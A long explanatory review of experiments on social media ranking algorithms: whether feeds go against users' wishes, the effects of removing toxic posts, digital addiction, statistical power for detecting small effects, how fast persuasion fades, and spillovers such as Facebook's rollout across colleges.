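Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets each person had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Giving people what they ask for could therefore strengthen echo chambers. But the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents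 to include.

The study is an audit, not a randomized trial of using one feed or the other. It compares what each feed selected for the same person, so differences between users can't explain differences between the feeds. But the chronological feed is an imperfect baseline, because the algorithm may have influenced whom people followed.

### Arguing with posts that clash with one's values

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared people's feeds with their basic values. The researchers recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024 and gave them a questionnaire on 19 values, such as tradition, tolerance and caring for others. A browser extension saved posts from each person's "Following" and "For You" feeds, and an AI model identified the values each post expressed.

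*Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) found that posts from accounts people followed generally matched their values. But the more a person cared about a value, the less the algorithm tended to promote posts expressing it. Across the platform, the algorithm boosted posts about following rules, security and tradition, and suppressed posts about caring for others, dependability and protecting nature.

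To find out why, the researchers tracked what participants did on X over the next 24 hours. The posts people liked or reposted generally matched their values. The posts they replied to matched less well, and those that Democrats replied to were, on average, slightly at odds with their values. Replies were only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but X's ranking weighted them heavily. Epstein and his coauthors propose that this creates a loop in which people argue with a post they dislike and the algorithm responds by showing them more like it.

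Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) exaggerates when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. They engaged mostly with posts that matched their values.

The study is observational, and the loop is a hypothesis. The researchers did not change how often people replied or how much weight the algorithm gave a reply, and other factors could explain part of the mismatch. People follow accounts that share their values, so if the "For You" feed adds posts from strangers, it will match those values less well even if the algorithm ignores both values and replies. Posts that were popular across the whole platform also tended to fit Republican values better, so an algorithm that promoted popular posts to everyone would give Democrats a worse match whether or not they replied.

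The mismatch was larger for Democrats, more than four times as large according to the researchers' article in Fast Company Middle East. The article attributes this to Democrats objecting more to the posts they reply to, but Epstein told 404 Media that he would need to do more research to explain the difference.

X did not comment on the study, but its former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded in a post on August 18, 2026. Bier confirmed that the ranking had once favored replies but said this was "no longer true". In the part of the post reproduced in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, Bier writes that the model predicting replies had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait (posts meant to provoke anger), and that the company knew angry replies were leading people to see more of it. In July, X had therefore multiplied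 the weight of predicted replies by 15 for posts by friends, which Bier said had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

Bier's admission is better evidence for the loop than anything in the study, because X can observe what happens when it changes the weight of a reply. Outsiders would need X's data to check the size of the improvement. If Bier is right, the company could greatly weaken the loop by adjusting one part of a formula, which users could not do themselves.

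People may welcome posts that clash with their values because they want to know what their opponents are saying. Epstein himself guesses that many people care about seeing a diverse range of posts, though he says he has no data on this. The question that Milli's team asked about each tweet is therefore a more direct way to judge whether a feed goes against people's wishes than a comparison of values.

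### What happens when toxic posts disappear?

If people really dislike hostile posts, removing those posts might make a platform more attractive. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested this in a randomized experiment with 742 users in the summer of 2022. For six weeks, a browser extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from the treatment group. The researchers counted a post as toxic if their software predicted that more than 30% of people would call it toxic. The extension hid 7% of what the treatment group would have seen. The recruitment materials did not mention toxicity.

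Participants used the platforms less. An index of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations, and time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or about 9%. They saw 27% fewer ads on Facebook, so a company that removed these posts could lose money. They spent 1.8 minutes more per day on other websites, mainly other social media such as Reddit. The posts and comments they wrote became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter.

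A revealed-preference reading implies that these people had lost something they enjoyed, but they may instead have disliked toxic posts and been unable to resist reading the arguments underneath. To test which explanation was right, the researchers ran a second randomized experiment, a survey of 4,120 people. Respondents who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing extra for it. The researchers then asked how much money people would want for reading similar posts in a later task.

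The evidence is only suggestive, but people seemed to want more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, which would mean that they found it unpleasant even though such posts drew them in. They did not want more money to read a post with swearing but no hate, and they found it more entertaining than a cleaner version. So people may be drawn to hateful posts that they don't want to see, but there is no sign of this for swearing.

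A later experiment makes it harder to say that people would be better off without toxic posts. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) used a similar extension on Facebook, X and Reddit with 664 randomly assigned users. Hiding toxic posts for six weeks raised symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 SD, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of posts at random had no such effect, so the cause was probably not just having fewer posts in the feed.

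Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations. The increase was larger for people who saw more posts from peers and close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, which is organized around topics more than friendships. The researchers conclude that toxic posts often carry news about people the user cares about. Among the political posts that the extension removed and whose side could be identified, most came from the user's own side.

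This finding needs replication. Stray and colleagues, who shared experimental software with this team, found no significant change in well-being, although one of their rankings moved insults down the feed without hiding them. But if the finding holds up, researchers can't assume that someone who complains about a post would be better off without it.

### How much use goes beyond what people intend?

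People may also object to the time a feed takes up, whatever it shows them. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a randomized experiment with about 2,000 American adults in 2020. An app recorded the time participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The economists define addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems. Habit formation means that using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow. Self-control problems mean that people use something more today than they would have chosen in advance. A habit alone need not be bad, since practicing the piano can become a habit.

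To measure habit formation, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments ended, this group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the next three weeks, 12 minutes less. This fits the 2018 Facebook experiment, in which people also used the platform less after a paid break.

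To measure self-control problems, they let another random group set daily time limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, so people usually couldn't override it when tempted. Someone who always stuck to their plans would gain nothing from such a limit, but 78% of the group, without being paid to, set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. The group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. People were willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three more weeks of access to the feature.

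The paper's best-known figure is that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. This estimate comes from a model, while the 22 minutes comes from an experiment. The model's number is larger because habits compound the problem, since an extra half hour today makes people want to use the apps more tomorrow. The estimate depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade and how people respond to the cost of using an app.

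The experiment was also limited by its timing, early in the pandemic, and its reliance on volunteers. Reweighting the sample to resemble American adults raised the estimate. The surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, so simply adding the feature to a phone would probably have less effect.

People vary widely around this average. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report in a policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*, that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% of participants did not want to change their phone use, while about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth.

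A simple tool for setting limits gave people back some control over their time. Those who used it reported that their screen time came closer to their ideal, but their overall well-being did not improve significantly. Among people paid to cut back, well-being rose slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better.

Ranking may cause only part of the problem. In March 2026, a US court held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms, but such designs can include notifications and endless scrolling as well as ranking. The limits applied to whole apps, including some web browsers. Guess's chronological-feed experiment is stronger evidence that ranking itself increases use, but it did not show how much of the extra time people regretted.

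### Wanting everyone to leave

People can benefit greatly from platforms even when they regret overusing them. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of self-control problems at about $20 billion a year for American social media users. They cite estimates that individual platforms give Americans benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year. Economists typically estimate such benefits by asking how much people would have to be paid to give up a platform while everyone else stays on it.

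In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) argue that this method misses the harm a platform does to people who don't use it. Suppose a student would want $50 to leave Instagram for a month because her friends make all their plans there. If she and her friends all left together, they would make their plans elsewhere, and she would pay $10 for that to happen. The method records a benefit of $50, although she would prefer a world without Instagram.

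In a 2023 working paper, Bursztyn and colleagues measured the value of TikTok and Instagram to college students in experiments where real money depended on the answers. The usual method, which leaves out effects on non-users, gave positive values. When the researchers included those effects, the values turned negative, meaning that on average students would pay for everyone, themselves included, to leave. The paper also reports that large shares of active users would prefer each platform not to exist.

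These students may have perfect self-control. Each stays because the others stay, so a time limit or a chronological feed would not help. In the terms of the first section, they are failing to get a collective outcome they want, which is different from acting against their considered wishes. People could be stuck in the same way on a platform with no ranking algorithm. The results come from college students and two platforms, and may not apply to older users, whose friends may rely less on social media.

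### Why do most people keep the algorithm?

Defenders of feed algorithms can reply that what people say they prefer is unreliable. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* (2026), 46% of Americans said they preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Yet in the X experiment by Gauthier's team, 76% of participants had been using the algorithmic feed before the study, although they could switch to the chronological one with one tap. Perhaps people tell pollsters they want a chronological feed because it sounds fairer, but find it dull when they use it.

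The two figures describe different groups, since most Americans are not regular users of X. Among the heaviest social media users in the YouGov survey, 44% preferred the algorithm and 38% the chronological feed. That 44% is closer to 76% but still well below it. Heavy users may know better what the algorithm does for them, or they may use social media heavily because they like the algorithm.

Keeping the algorithm is also weak evidence of wanting it, because it is X's default. Some people never look for a setting, and others may not know it exists. A better test would ask new users to choose a feed with neither option preselected, then ask them again a month later. Even then, people might open the "For You" tab every evening in the moment when they would not choose to in advance.

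The most informative evidence comes from choices people make ahead of time that require them to give something up, such as accepting a time limit or forgoing money to keep it. These choices are harder to dismiss as talk, and they don't depend on what people do when tempted. By this standard, many people use social media more than they would like, but most of their use probably matches their wishes. There is less evidence that ranking itself works against users' wishes, and it comes mainly from how Milli's participants rated political tweets and from Bier's account of replies.

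A gap between what people say they want and what they do can reveal only influence that they still object to. Some of the 42% in the addiction experiment who wanted no change may have been content all along, while others may have come to want what the apps gave them.

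## How small an effect can these experiments detect?

Comparing randomly assigned groups could reveal an influence that users no longer object to, but only if the effect is large enough to distinguish from chance variation. A study's minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that it would detect with a given probability, usually 80%.

### The formula

Suppose researchers survey n people in each of two groups and measure the outcome in SDs. Each group's average typically misses the true average by 1/√n SD. The difference between the two averages therefore has a typical error (its standard error) of √(2/n) SD. With 1,000 people per group, that is about 0.045 SD.

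In the usual 5% test, a difference counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the estimate would fall short about half the time. For the estimate to pass the test 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The sum of the two is 2.8:

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √(2/n)

This is the equal-groups case of a general formula from J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials of anti-poverty programs.

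The imaginary Facebook study in the first section had 1,000 people per group, so its minimum detectable effect was 0.125 SD, or 3.8 degrees on the feeling thermometer. It found a difference of only 1.5 degrees. If that was the true effect, the study had a 20% chance of getting a statistically significant result, according to the formula in EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Statistical Power*.

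The formula also gives the number of people needed to detect an effect of size d:

n = 15.7 ÷ d²

Detecting an effect of 0.03 SD, about the smallest that the ranking experiments can detect, requires about 17,400 people per group. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people.

Researchers can reduce this number by surveying people before the experiment as well as after it. Someone who dislikes the other party in September will probably still dislike it in December, and the earlier survey lets researchers subtract that stable part. If the correlation between the earlier and later answers is r, the required sample shrinks to 1 − r² of its former size. With a correlation of 0.8, that is 36%, or 6,300 people per group.

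A correlation of 0.8 between baseline and later measurements is realistic for feelings about parties. Nyhan's team could detect an effect of 0.019 SD on affective polarization with 23,377 people. Without baseline data, an experiment that split the same number of people into two equal groups could detect only effects of 0.037 SD or more. A baseline correlation of about 0.85 would account for the difference.

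*The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) recommends baseline surveys as one of several ways to make such experiments affordable. But people who have already answered a question may try to be consistent the second time. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) checked this by rerunning six classic experiments with 13,163 people, and favors asking twice in most cases.

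Even the largest independent ranking experiment was close to the limit of what it could detect. Stray and colleagues found an effect of 0.027 SD that was significant at the 5% level, so the standard error was at most 0.014 SD. If it was near that maximum, the minimum detectable effect was about 0.039 SD, and the experiment had only about a 50% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.027 SD.

### A drift too slow to see

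Suppose a feed makes its users 0.02 SD more polarized each year, and the effect adds up. That would be nearly three-quarters of the average yearly growth in American affective polarization, by Cunningham's figures. This is how many people an experiment would need to detect it, without a baseline survey:

| Length of experiment | Effect by the end | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 0.0027 SD | 2.2 million |
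| 6 months | 0.01 SD | 157,000 |
| 1 year | 0.02 SD | 39,200 |
| 10 years | 0.2 SD | 390 |

A baseline survey with a correlation of 0.8 would cut the first figure to about 780,000 participants, which is still far more than any of the survey experiments on feeds has recruited. So a null result after seven weeks is almost no evidence against a drift of this size.

If an effect accumulates over time, doubling the length of an experiment helps detect it as much as quadrupling the number of people. A ten-year experiment would need only a few hundred people per group, but they would have to stay in their assigned groups the whole time, while the platform changed its algorithm every few weeks.

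Adding participants would also not remove errors that aren't due to chance. In the X experiment, an extra 1.8% of the people told to change feeds dropped out. If they had been half a standard deviation (SD) more liberal than those who stayed, their absence alone would have shifted the group's average by about 0.01 SD. That shift is roughly four times the seven-week drift in the table, and it would be just as large with 2 million people per group.

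### Adding up, leveling off or fading

The ten-year figure depends on the assumption that each week's influence lasts and adds to that of earlier weeks. Instead, people may change up to a point and then stop, or each week's influence may fade, so that the effect lasts only while they keep using the feed.

To compare these patterns, suppose a feed has an effect of 0.03 SD after three months in all three. In the second pattern, the distance to the ceiling halves every four weeks. In the third, each week's influence halves every four weeks.

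| Pattern | After 3 months | After 1 year | After 10 years | Feed switched off after 1 year, measured 3 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up | 0.030 SD | 0.12 SD | 1.2 SD | 0.12 SD |
| Leveling off | 0.030 SD | 0.034 SD | 0.034 SD | 0.034 SD |
| Fading | 0.030 SD | 0.034 SD | 0.034 SD | 0.004 SD |

An experiment that stops at three months can't show whether the effect is adding up, leveling off or fading. Measuring again after a year would show whether it is adding up, and about 2,100 people per group would be enough to tell 0.12 SD from 0.034 SD. But leveling off and fading look identical while people use the feed, because new influence replaces old influence as fast as it wears off. To separate those two, researchers have to switch the feed off and survey people again later, which takes about 17,400 people per group in this example.

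The table also suggests that an effect this large cannot keep accumulating at the same rate. After ten years it would reach 1.2 SD, which is more than American affective polarization grew over 40 years. The experiment on X also supports this, since people who had used the algorithm for seven weeks gave much the same answers as long-term users.

But real effects can combine these patterns. Most of an effect might fade within weeks while a small part stays and adds up. Any short experiment would then mostly measure the temporary part, even though the permanent part would dominate after ten years.

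### How fast does persuasion wear off?

The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers try to change people's minds once and survey them later. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) combined the results of 77 treatments meant to reduce hostility between Democrats and Republicans. The average treatment reduced hostility by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, but the effect decayed within two weeks.

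Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025) describes two new experiments that tested whether additional treatments help. In one, some of the 3,500 respondents received several treatments at once. In the other, some of the more than 5,000 respondents received a repeat treatment later. Neither approach made the effect substantially larger or longer-lasting. This is evidence that the effects of treatments don't simply add up, but it isn't evidence against a small permanent effect that remains after the rest fades. Even if the second experiment had split 5,000 people into just two groups, its minimum detectable effect without baseline data would have been 0.08 SD.

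Opinions about policy seem to last longer than feelings about parties. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed a political issue with a chatbot for an average of nine minutes. A month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, waited much longer. They surveyed 2,782 people again five to ten months after a conversation about British policy:

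| Persuader | Effect right after the conversation | Effect months later (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) |

Persuasion apparently fades quickly at first and then more slowly. About 14% of the chatbots' effect remained after a median of ten months. If the effect had kept shrinking to 40% of its size every month, only about a ten-thousandth would have been left. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different AI models, and the interval around the 14% runs from 3% to 26%. Effects on actions may fade faster than effects on opinions, since the AI's effect on donations to charity was undetectable about four and a half months later.

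Some effects seem to last. *Durably reducing partisan animosity through multiple scalable treatments* (Hall, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) reports lasting reductions in hostility. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot's effect on moral judgments had not faded after two weeks, but the study had only about 50 participants, so the result is very uncertain. The improvement from unfollowing hyperpartisan influencers lasted at least six months, but participants' feeds also stayed different, which may have kept renewing an effect that would otherwise have faded.

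The hardest question to test is whether the effects of repeated exposure add up. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) had thousands of Americans read short partisan news articles about legalizing marijuana. Two weeks after reading a single Fox News article, people were still 0.21 SD more conservative on the issue than people who had read about grocery shopping. An MSNBC article had no significant effect.

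Some people read a second article a week after the first. The researchers could not tell whether it added anything, because their estimate for two Fox articles ranged from about −5 to almost 6 times the effect of one. They calculate that even if a second article had as much effect as the first, the simplest adequate experiment would need 12,146 people, and their original design 36,439. They conclude that experiments on a realistic scale can't measure how effects accumulate without strong assumptions.

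A feed delivers many more than two doses. Suppose, purely for illustration, that three months on a feed has an effect of 0.03 SD and that 14% of that effect is permanent, as with the AI conversations. The permanent part would be 0.004 SD, and an experiment would need almost 900,000 people per group to detect it. If every three months added that much, the total would grow by about 0.017 SD a year, close to the slow drift described above. Nobody has shown that this happens, but the finding that most persuasion fades does not rule it out.

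### What millions of users reveal

Two experiments by Facebook show what much larger samples can detect. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes one of them. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million American users a message at the top of their feeds that encouraged them to vote, with an "I Voted" button and pictures of friends who had already clicked it. A control group of 613,096 saw no message.

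The researchers could match 6.3 million users to public voting records. The message raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, or roughly 0.008 SD, with a standard error of 0.17 points. The minimum detectable effect was therefore 2.8 × 0.17, or about 0.48 points, which is larger than the effect they found.

This is because the smaller group limits the precision. If people in the control group were matched to voting records at the same rate as everyone else, only about 63,000 of them were matched, and adding millions more people to the treatment group hardly improved it. Splitting the same 6.3 million people evenly would have cut the minimum detectable effect to about 0.1 points. An experiment can therefore be much less sensitive than its total number of users suggests.

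*Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election. Turnout was 74.08% among people assigned to get the messages and 73.91% among people assigned to get none, a difference that was not significant. Adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010 raised the estimate from 0.17 to 0.24 percentage points and made it significant. The confidence interval narrowed by only about a tenth, so the result became significant mainly because the estimate rose. Presumably, the group without messages had by chance included slightly more habitual voters.

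The other experiment changed the feed itself. For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some of the posts with positive words from one group of users and some of the posts with negative words from another. Each group had its own control group, from which Facebook hid a similar share of posts at random. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the results for 689,003 users, with about 155,000 in each of the four groups.

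People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand words in their own posts, a drop of 0.02 SD. They also used slightly more negative words. The paper gives this second effect as 0.001 SD, which must be a mistake, because with groups of this size the reported test statistic of 2.71 implies an effect of about 0.01 SD. That is also the experiment's minimum detectable effect. Detecting an effect of 0.001 SD would take almost 16 million people per group.

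Facebook could measure such small effects because it counted words automatically and did not ask users to sign up. The journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, later wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the company may not have fully followed the principles of informed consent. Word counts are also a limited measure of emotion, because people may match the tone of their friends' posts without feeling any different. Finding out how they feel generally requires asking them.

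### Are "years of polarization" a fair measure?

Effects in SDs mean little to most readers, so researchers often convert them into years of growth in polarization. Stray and colleagues divide their 1.5 degrees by an average growth of 0.6 degrees a year and get two and a half years. An effect that sounds trivial can therefore be large compared with the yearly change in a whole country.

But the number of years depends on the scale. On the polarization index, the same experiment's effect equals only about one year of growth, by Cunningham's figures. The conversion also hides uncertainty. Judging by their confidence interval, the three years that Piccardi and colleagues report could be anything from less than three months to almost six years.

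The more serious problem is that the growth in polarization has lasted, while an experimental effect may not. If polarization grows by 0.6 degrees a year, the average treatment reviewed by Holliday and colleagues would reverse nine years of growth, yet its effect decayed within two weeks. Converting an effect into years of polarization is a reasonable way to express its size on the day of the survey, but it doesn't show that a feed could permanently undo those years.

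### Do tiny effects matter?

Kramer and colleagues argue that such small effects matter, because even an effect of 0.001 SD would have changed hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions on Facebook every day in early 2013. Pew Research Center questioned whether such tiny shifts were evidence of an alarming "massive-scale contagion", and suggested that many people would be unconcerned by them.

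Multiplying an effect by the number of users is not very informative, because even a tiny effect adds up to a large total across a billion people. If everyone's mood fell by 0.001 SD, the drop would matter far less to each person than a bad night's sleep.

The argument from scale is stronger when a small change can alter a collective decision. Bond and colleagues point out that George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. If a message reached 5 million people in a state and raised their turnout by 0.39 percentage points, it would bring 19,500 extra voters to the polls. If 51.4% of them voted for one of two candidates and the rest for the other, the first would gain a net 546 votes or so, enough to reverse a result like Florida's, but an even split would leave the margin unchanged.

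Small effects also matter more when they are consistently in the same direction. Suppose a feed moved opinion by 0.02 SD a year and the effects lasted. After ten years, the typical shift would be about 0.06 SD if the direction varied at random from year to year, and 0.2 SD if it stayed the same.

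## What do experiments on individual users miss?

Adding participants and years to an experiment makes it better at detecting effects that differ between its groups, but not effects that both groups share, such as a change in what newspapers print. Shared effects cancel out when researchers compare the groups. A spillover is an effect that treating some people has on others.

### Two kinds of exposure

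Suppose an algorithm makes people more polarized both through their own feeds and through everyone else's:

change in polarization = 0.03 × own exposure + 0.20 × average exposure

Exposure runs from 0 (no algorithm) to 1 (always on), and the result is in standard deviations. The 0.03 is about the smallest effect that the ranking experiments could detect, and the 0.20 is invented.

Now suppose researchers switch the algorithm off for 10,000 people on a platform with 100 million users. Average exposure falls from 1 to 0.9999, which makes no practical difference to anyone:

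| Person | From own feed | From everyone's feeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group, algorithm on | 0.03 SD | 0.20 SD | 0.23 SD |
| Treatment group, algorithm off | 0 | 0.20 SD | 0.20 SD |
| Anyone, if the platform had no algorithm | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference in the experiment is 0.03 SD, which correctly measures the effect of one person switching the algorithm off. But if the whole platform dropped the algorithm, polarization would fall by 0.23 SD, nearly eight times as much. Even if researchers switched it off for a random half of all 100 million users, both groups would have an average exposure of 0.5, so the difference between them would still be 0.03 SD.

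Comparing users with non-users has the same weakness. In this model, other people's feeds make even someone who has never had an account 0.20 SD more polarized. Cunningham points out that American polarization grew among people without internet access. That growth is therefore evidence against a large personal effect, but not against a large shared one.

The shared part could also be zero, in which case 0.03 SD is the whole effect, or it could have the opposite sign. If it were −0.20 SD, the algorithm would make the population 0.17 SD less polarized overall, but would still appear to polarize people in the experiment. The experimental result would be the same in all three cases, so anyone who believes the shared part is large needs other evidence.

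### How one person's feed reaches another

The simplest way for an algorithm's influence to spread between users is through friends, who may repost what the algorithm showed them. People also adjust their writing to what they read. In the experiment that hid toxic posts, participants' own posts became less toxic, so their followers presumably saw less toxicity too.

Politicians compete for attention on the same feeds. WIK, a German research institute, argues in a discussion paper that ranking often makes negative campaigning and moral outrage more visible, which encourages politicians to communicate more aggressively. Voters who never use these feeds may then hear the more aggressive speeches on television. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, adds that even politicians who get their information from newspapers or television have to deal with constituents who don't.

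News outlets are another route. A newspaper that learns which headlines do well on ranked feeds may use the same style in print.

Platforms can also copy one another, so someone who leaves one feed may find much the same content on the next. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports that low-credibility accounts get more interactions per follower than credible accounts on every platform it studied except LinkedIn. Users' tastes may explain this as much as ranking does. Either way, creators get similar rewards for similar content on nearly all of these platforms.

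### Ranking as selection

In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that researchers have concentrated on whether ranked feeds change the people who view them and have neglected how ranking changes what people post. He describes ranking as a "selection environment" that rewards some messages. People who post learn which messages spread, and this gradually changes the supply of information for everyone. In his view, this explains how findings on short-term persuasion can be mixed even when the risks to the information ecosystem are serious.

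An invented example shows how large the gap between the two effects could be. Suppose half of all posts are angry, and ranking gives each angry post 10% more views than a calm one. People post more of whatever got views, so the ratio of angry to calm posts grows by 10% a month. After a year, 76% of all posts are angry. An experiment at that point would show 77.5% angry posts in the ranked feed and 76% in a chronological one. The difference is less than two percentage points, although ranking has raised the share of angry posts even in the chronological feed by 26 points.

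This can happen even if no creator changes their style, because creators whose usual posts do well may post more while others lose interest and quit. In the simulations by Krueger's team, copying the best-scoring learners had a similar effect on a population of programs that never planned ahead.

Clementson's article is a commentary without new experiments, but other research suggests that people respond to these rewards. In *From Likes to Trusts*, Ceylan and Wood (2026) report that users quickly learn, through likes, to share attention-grabbing posts, even inaccurate ones. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) cites research in which some creators believed that algorithms favor provocative content and adjusted what they made.

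Shim and Jhaver (2025), in *The Pin of Shame*, interviewed creators who publicly pin hostile comments on their own posts, partly in the hope that the algorithm will promote the quarrel. Some do this even though they know it may upset them. Shim and Jhaver point out that a belief about the algorithm motivates creators whether or not it is true. Creators may take months to notice that a company has changed its ranking formula, so a shared effect could outlast the rule that caused it.

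These studies make the route plausible, but they don't measure how much the supply of posts has changed or show that the change must be harmful. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) presents an economic model in which a platform recommends only content above a minimum quality. Some viewers get videos that aren't worth their time, but their attention gives creators a reason to make better ones, which benefits other viewers.

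Stray and colleagues also predict that polarization would fall by more than the 0.03 SD they measured if a platform adopted one of their alternative rankings for everyone, partly because creators would adapt to it. Their experiment could not test this because creators had no reason to change their posts for a few thousand people with a browser extension.

### Randomizing whole communities

To measure a shared effect, researchers have to change average exposure as well as individual exposure. The most direct way is to pick towns at random, have the platform switch the algorithm off for everyone in them, and compare them with other towns.

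In the model, this recovers the full 0.23 SD only if all the shared influence stays within each town. Suppose half of it comes from friends and local media and half from national politicians and newspapers. The national half reaches every town, so it still cancels out, and the experiment measures 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.13 SD.

The design also needs more participants. People in the same town tend to resemble one another, so 500 answers from one town are less informative than 500 from all over the country. If 2% of the variation in attitudes is between towns, each of those 500 people counts for about one-eleventh of an independent participant. Detecting an effect of 0.13 SD would then take about 10,200 people per group, spread over about 20 towns. That number is manageable, but only the platform can change the feed of an entire town.

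*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment on the same principle. Participants visited a simple news site one after another, chose an article from a ranked list, and could "highlight" it, which stood for liking or sharing. Their choices determined the ranking that later participants saw.

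The researchers compared two versions of the site. In one, everyone shared a single ranking, and highlights earned no bonus. In the other, highlights counted heavily, and there were separate rankings for left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers. In the strongest setting of the underlying model, a highlighted article gains 101 points, while one that is only clicked gains 1.

People with more extreme views highlighted more often, so their favorite articles rose to the top of the second version. Readers with more moderate views then clicked on those articles too. An experiment that changed the ranking for one reader at a time would have missed this, because everyone else's clicks would still have determined which articles were popular.

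The experiment measured only what people chose to read, and D'Ignazi and colleagues do not claim that it changed anyone's attitudes. The experiment also changed personalization and the bonus together, so estimates of their separate effects come from simulations. A site with a few hundred participants has no professional creators or politicians who could adapt to the ranking.

### Facebook's spread across colleges

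Facebook initially reached whole communities at different times, though not in random order. It opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then at one college after another until the general public could join in September 2006. By September 2005, the first 100 colleges to get it had 86 users for every 100 undergraduates.

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, combined the dates when 775 colleges got access to Facebook with more than 430,000 responses to a long-running survey of students' health. The survey had no question about who used Facebook. That helps here, because the results cover everyone at a college, including students who stayed off the site but whose friends were on it.

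They used difference-in-differences. Suppose mental health worsens by 0.10 SD at a college that has just got Facebook and by 0.02 SD over the same period at a college that doesn't have it yet. The estimated effect of Facebook is the difference, 0.08 SD. This assumes parallel trends, meaning that without Facebook both colleges would have changed by the same amount.

Braghieri and colleagues used this method to estimate that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. They equate this with a rise of two percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%. The effect grew over at least the first few semesters after Facebook arrived. They suspect that students' unfavorable comparisons of themselves with others contributed to the effect, because it was larger for groups more likely to miss out on social life, such as students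 living off campus.

In *thefacebook and mental health trends*, Dean Eckles (2023), a researcher who has worked for Facebook and Twitter, doubts that the evidence is strong. He notes that Facebook went to elite universities first and reached many community colleges late. Students at the earliest colleges had worse mental health before Facebook arrived, by about as much as the estimated effect. That gap makes it harder to believe that the groups would have changed in parallel without Facebook.

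The result also loses statistical significance if either the earliest or the latest group of colleges is left out. Without the earliest group, the estimate falls to 0.059 SD. Braghieri and colleagues replied that leaving out this group could bias the estimate downward, because its students had used Facebook longest and some were at higher risk. They also compared students at the same college who had different lengths of exposure, an analysis that does not rely on the assumption about trends across colleges.

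Even so, Eckles considers this approach promising because it includes the effects of friends' use, which other studies neglect. If those effects dominated as much as they do in the two-part model, we might expect the college result to be several times larger than results from individuals. But in the 2020 experiment, people who left Facebook reported an improvement of 0.060 SD in their emotional state, not far below the 0.085 SD in the college study. The two studies measured different outcomes in different years, so this is only weak evidence against a large shared effect on mental health.

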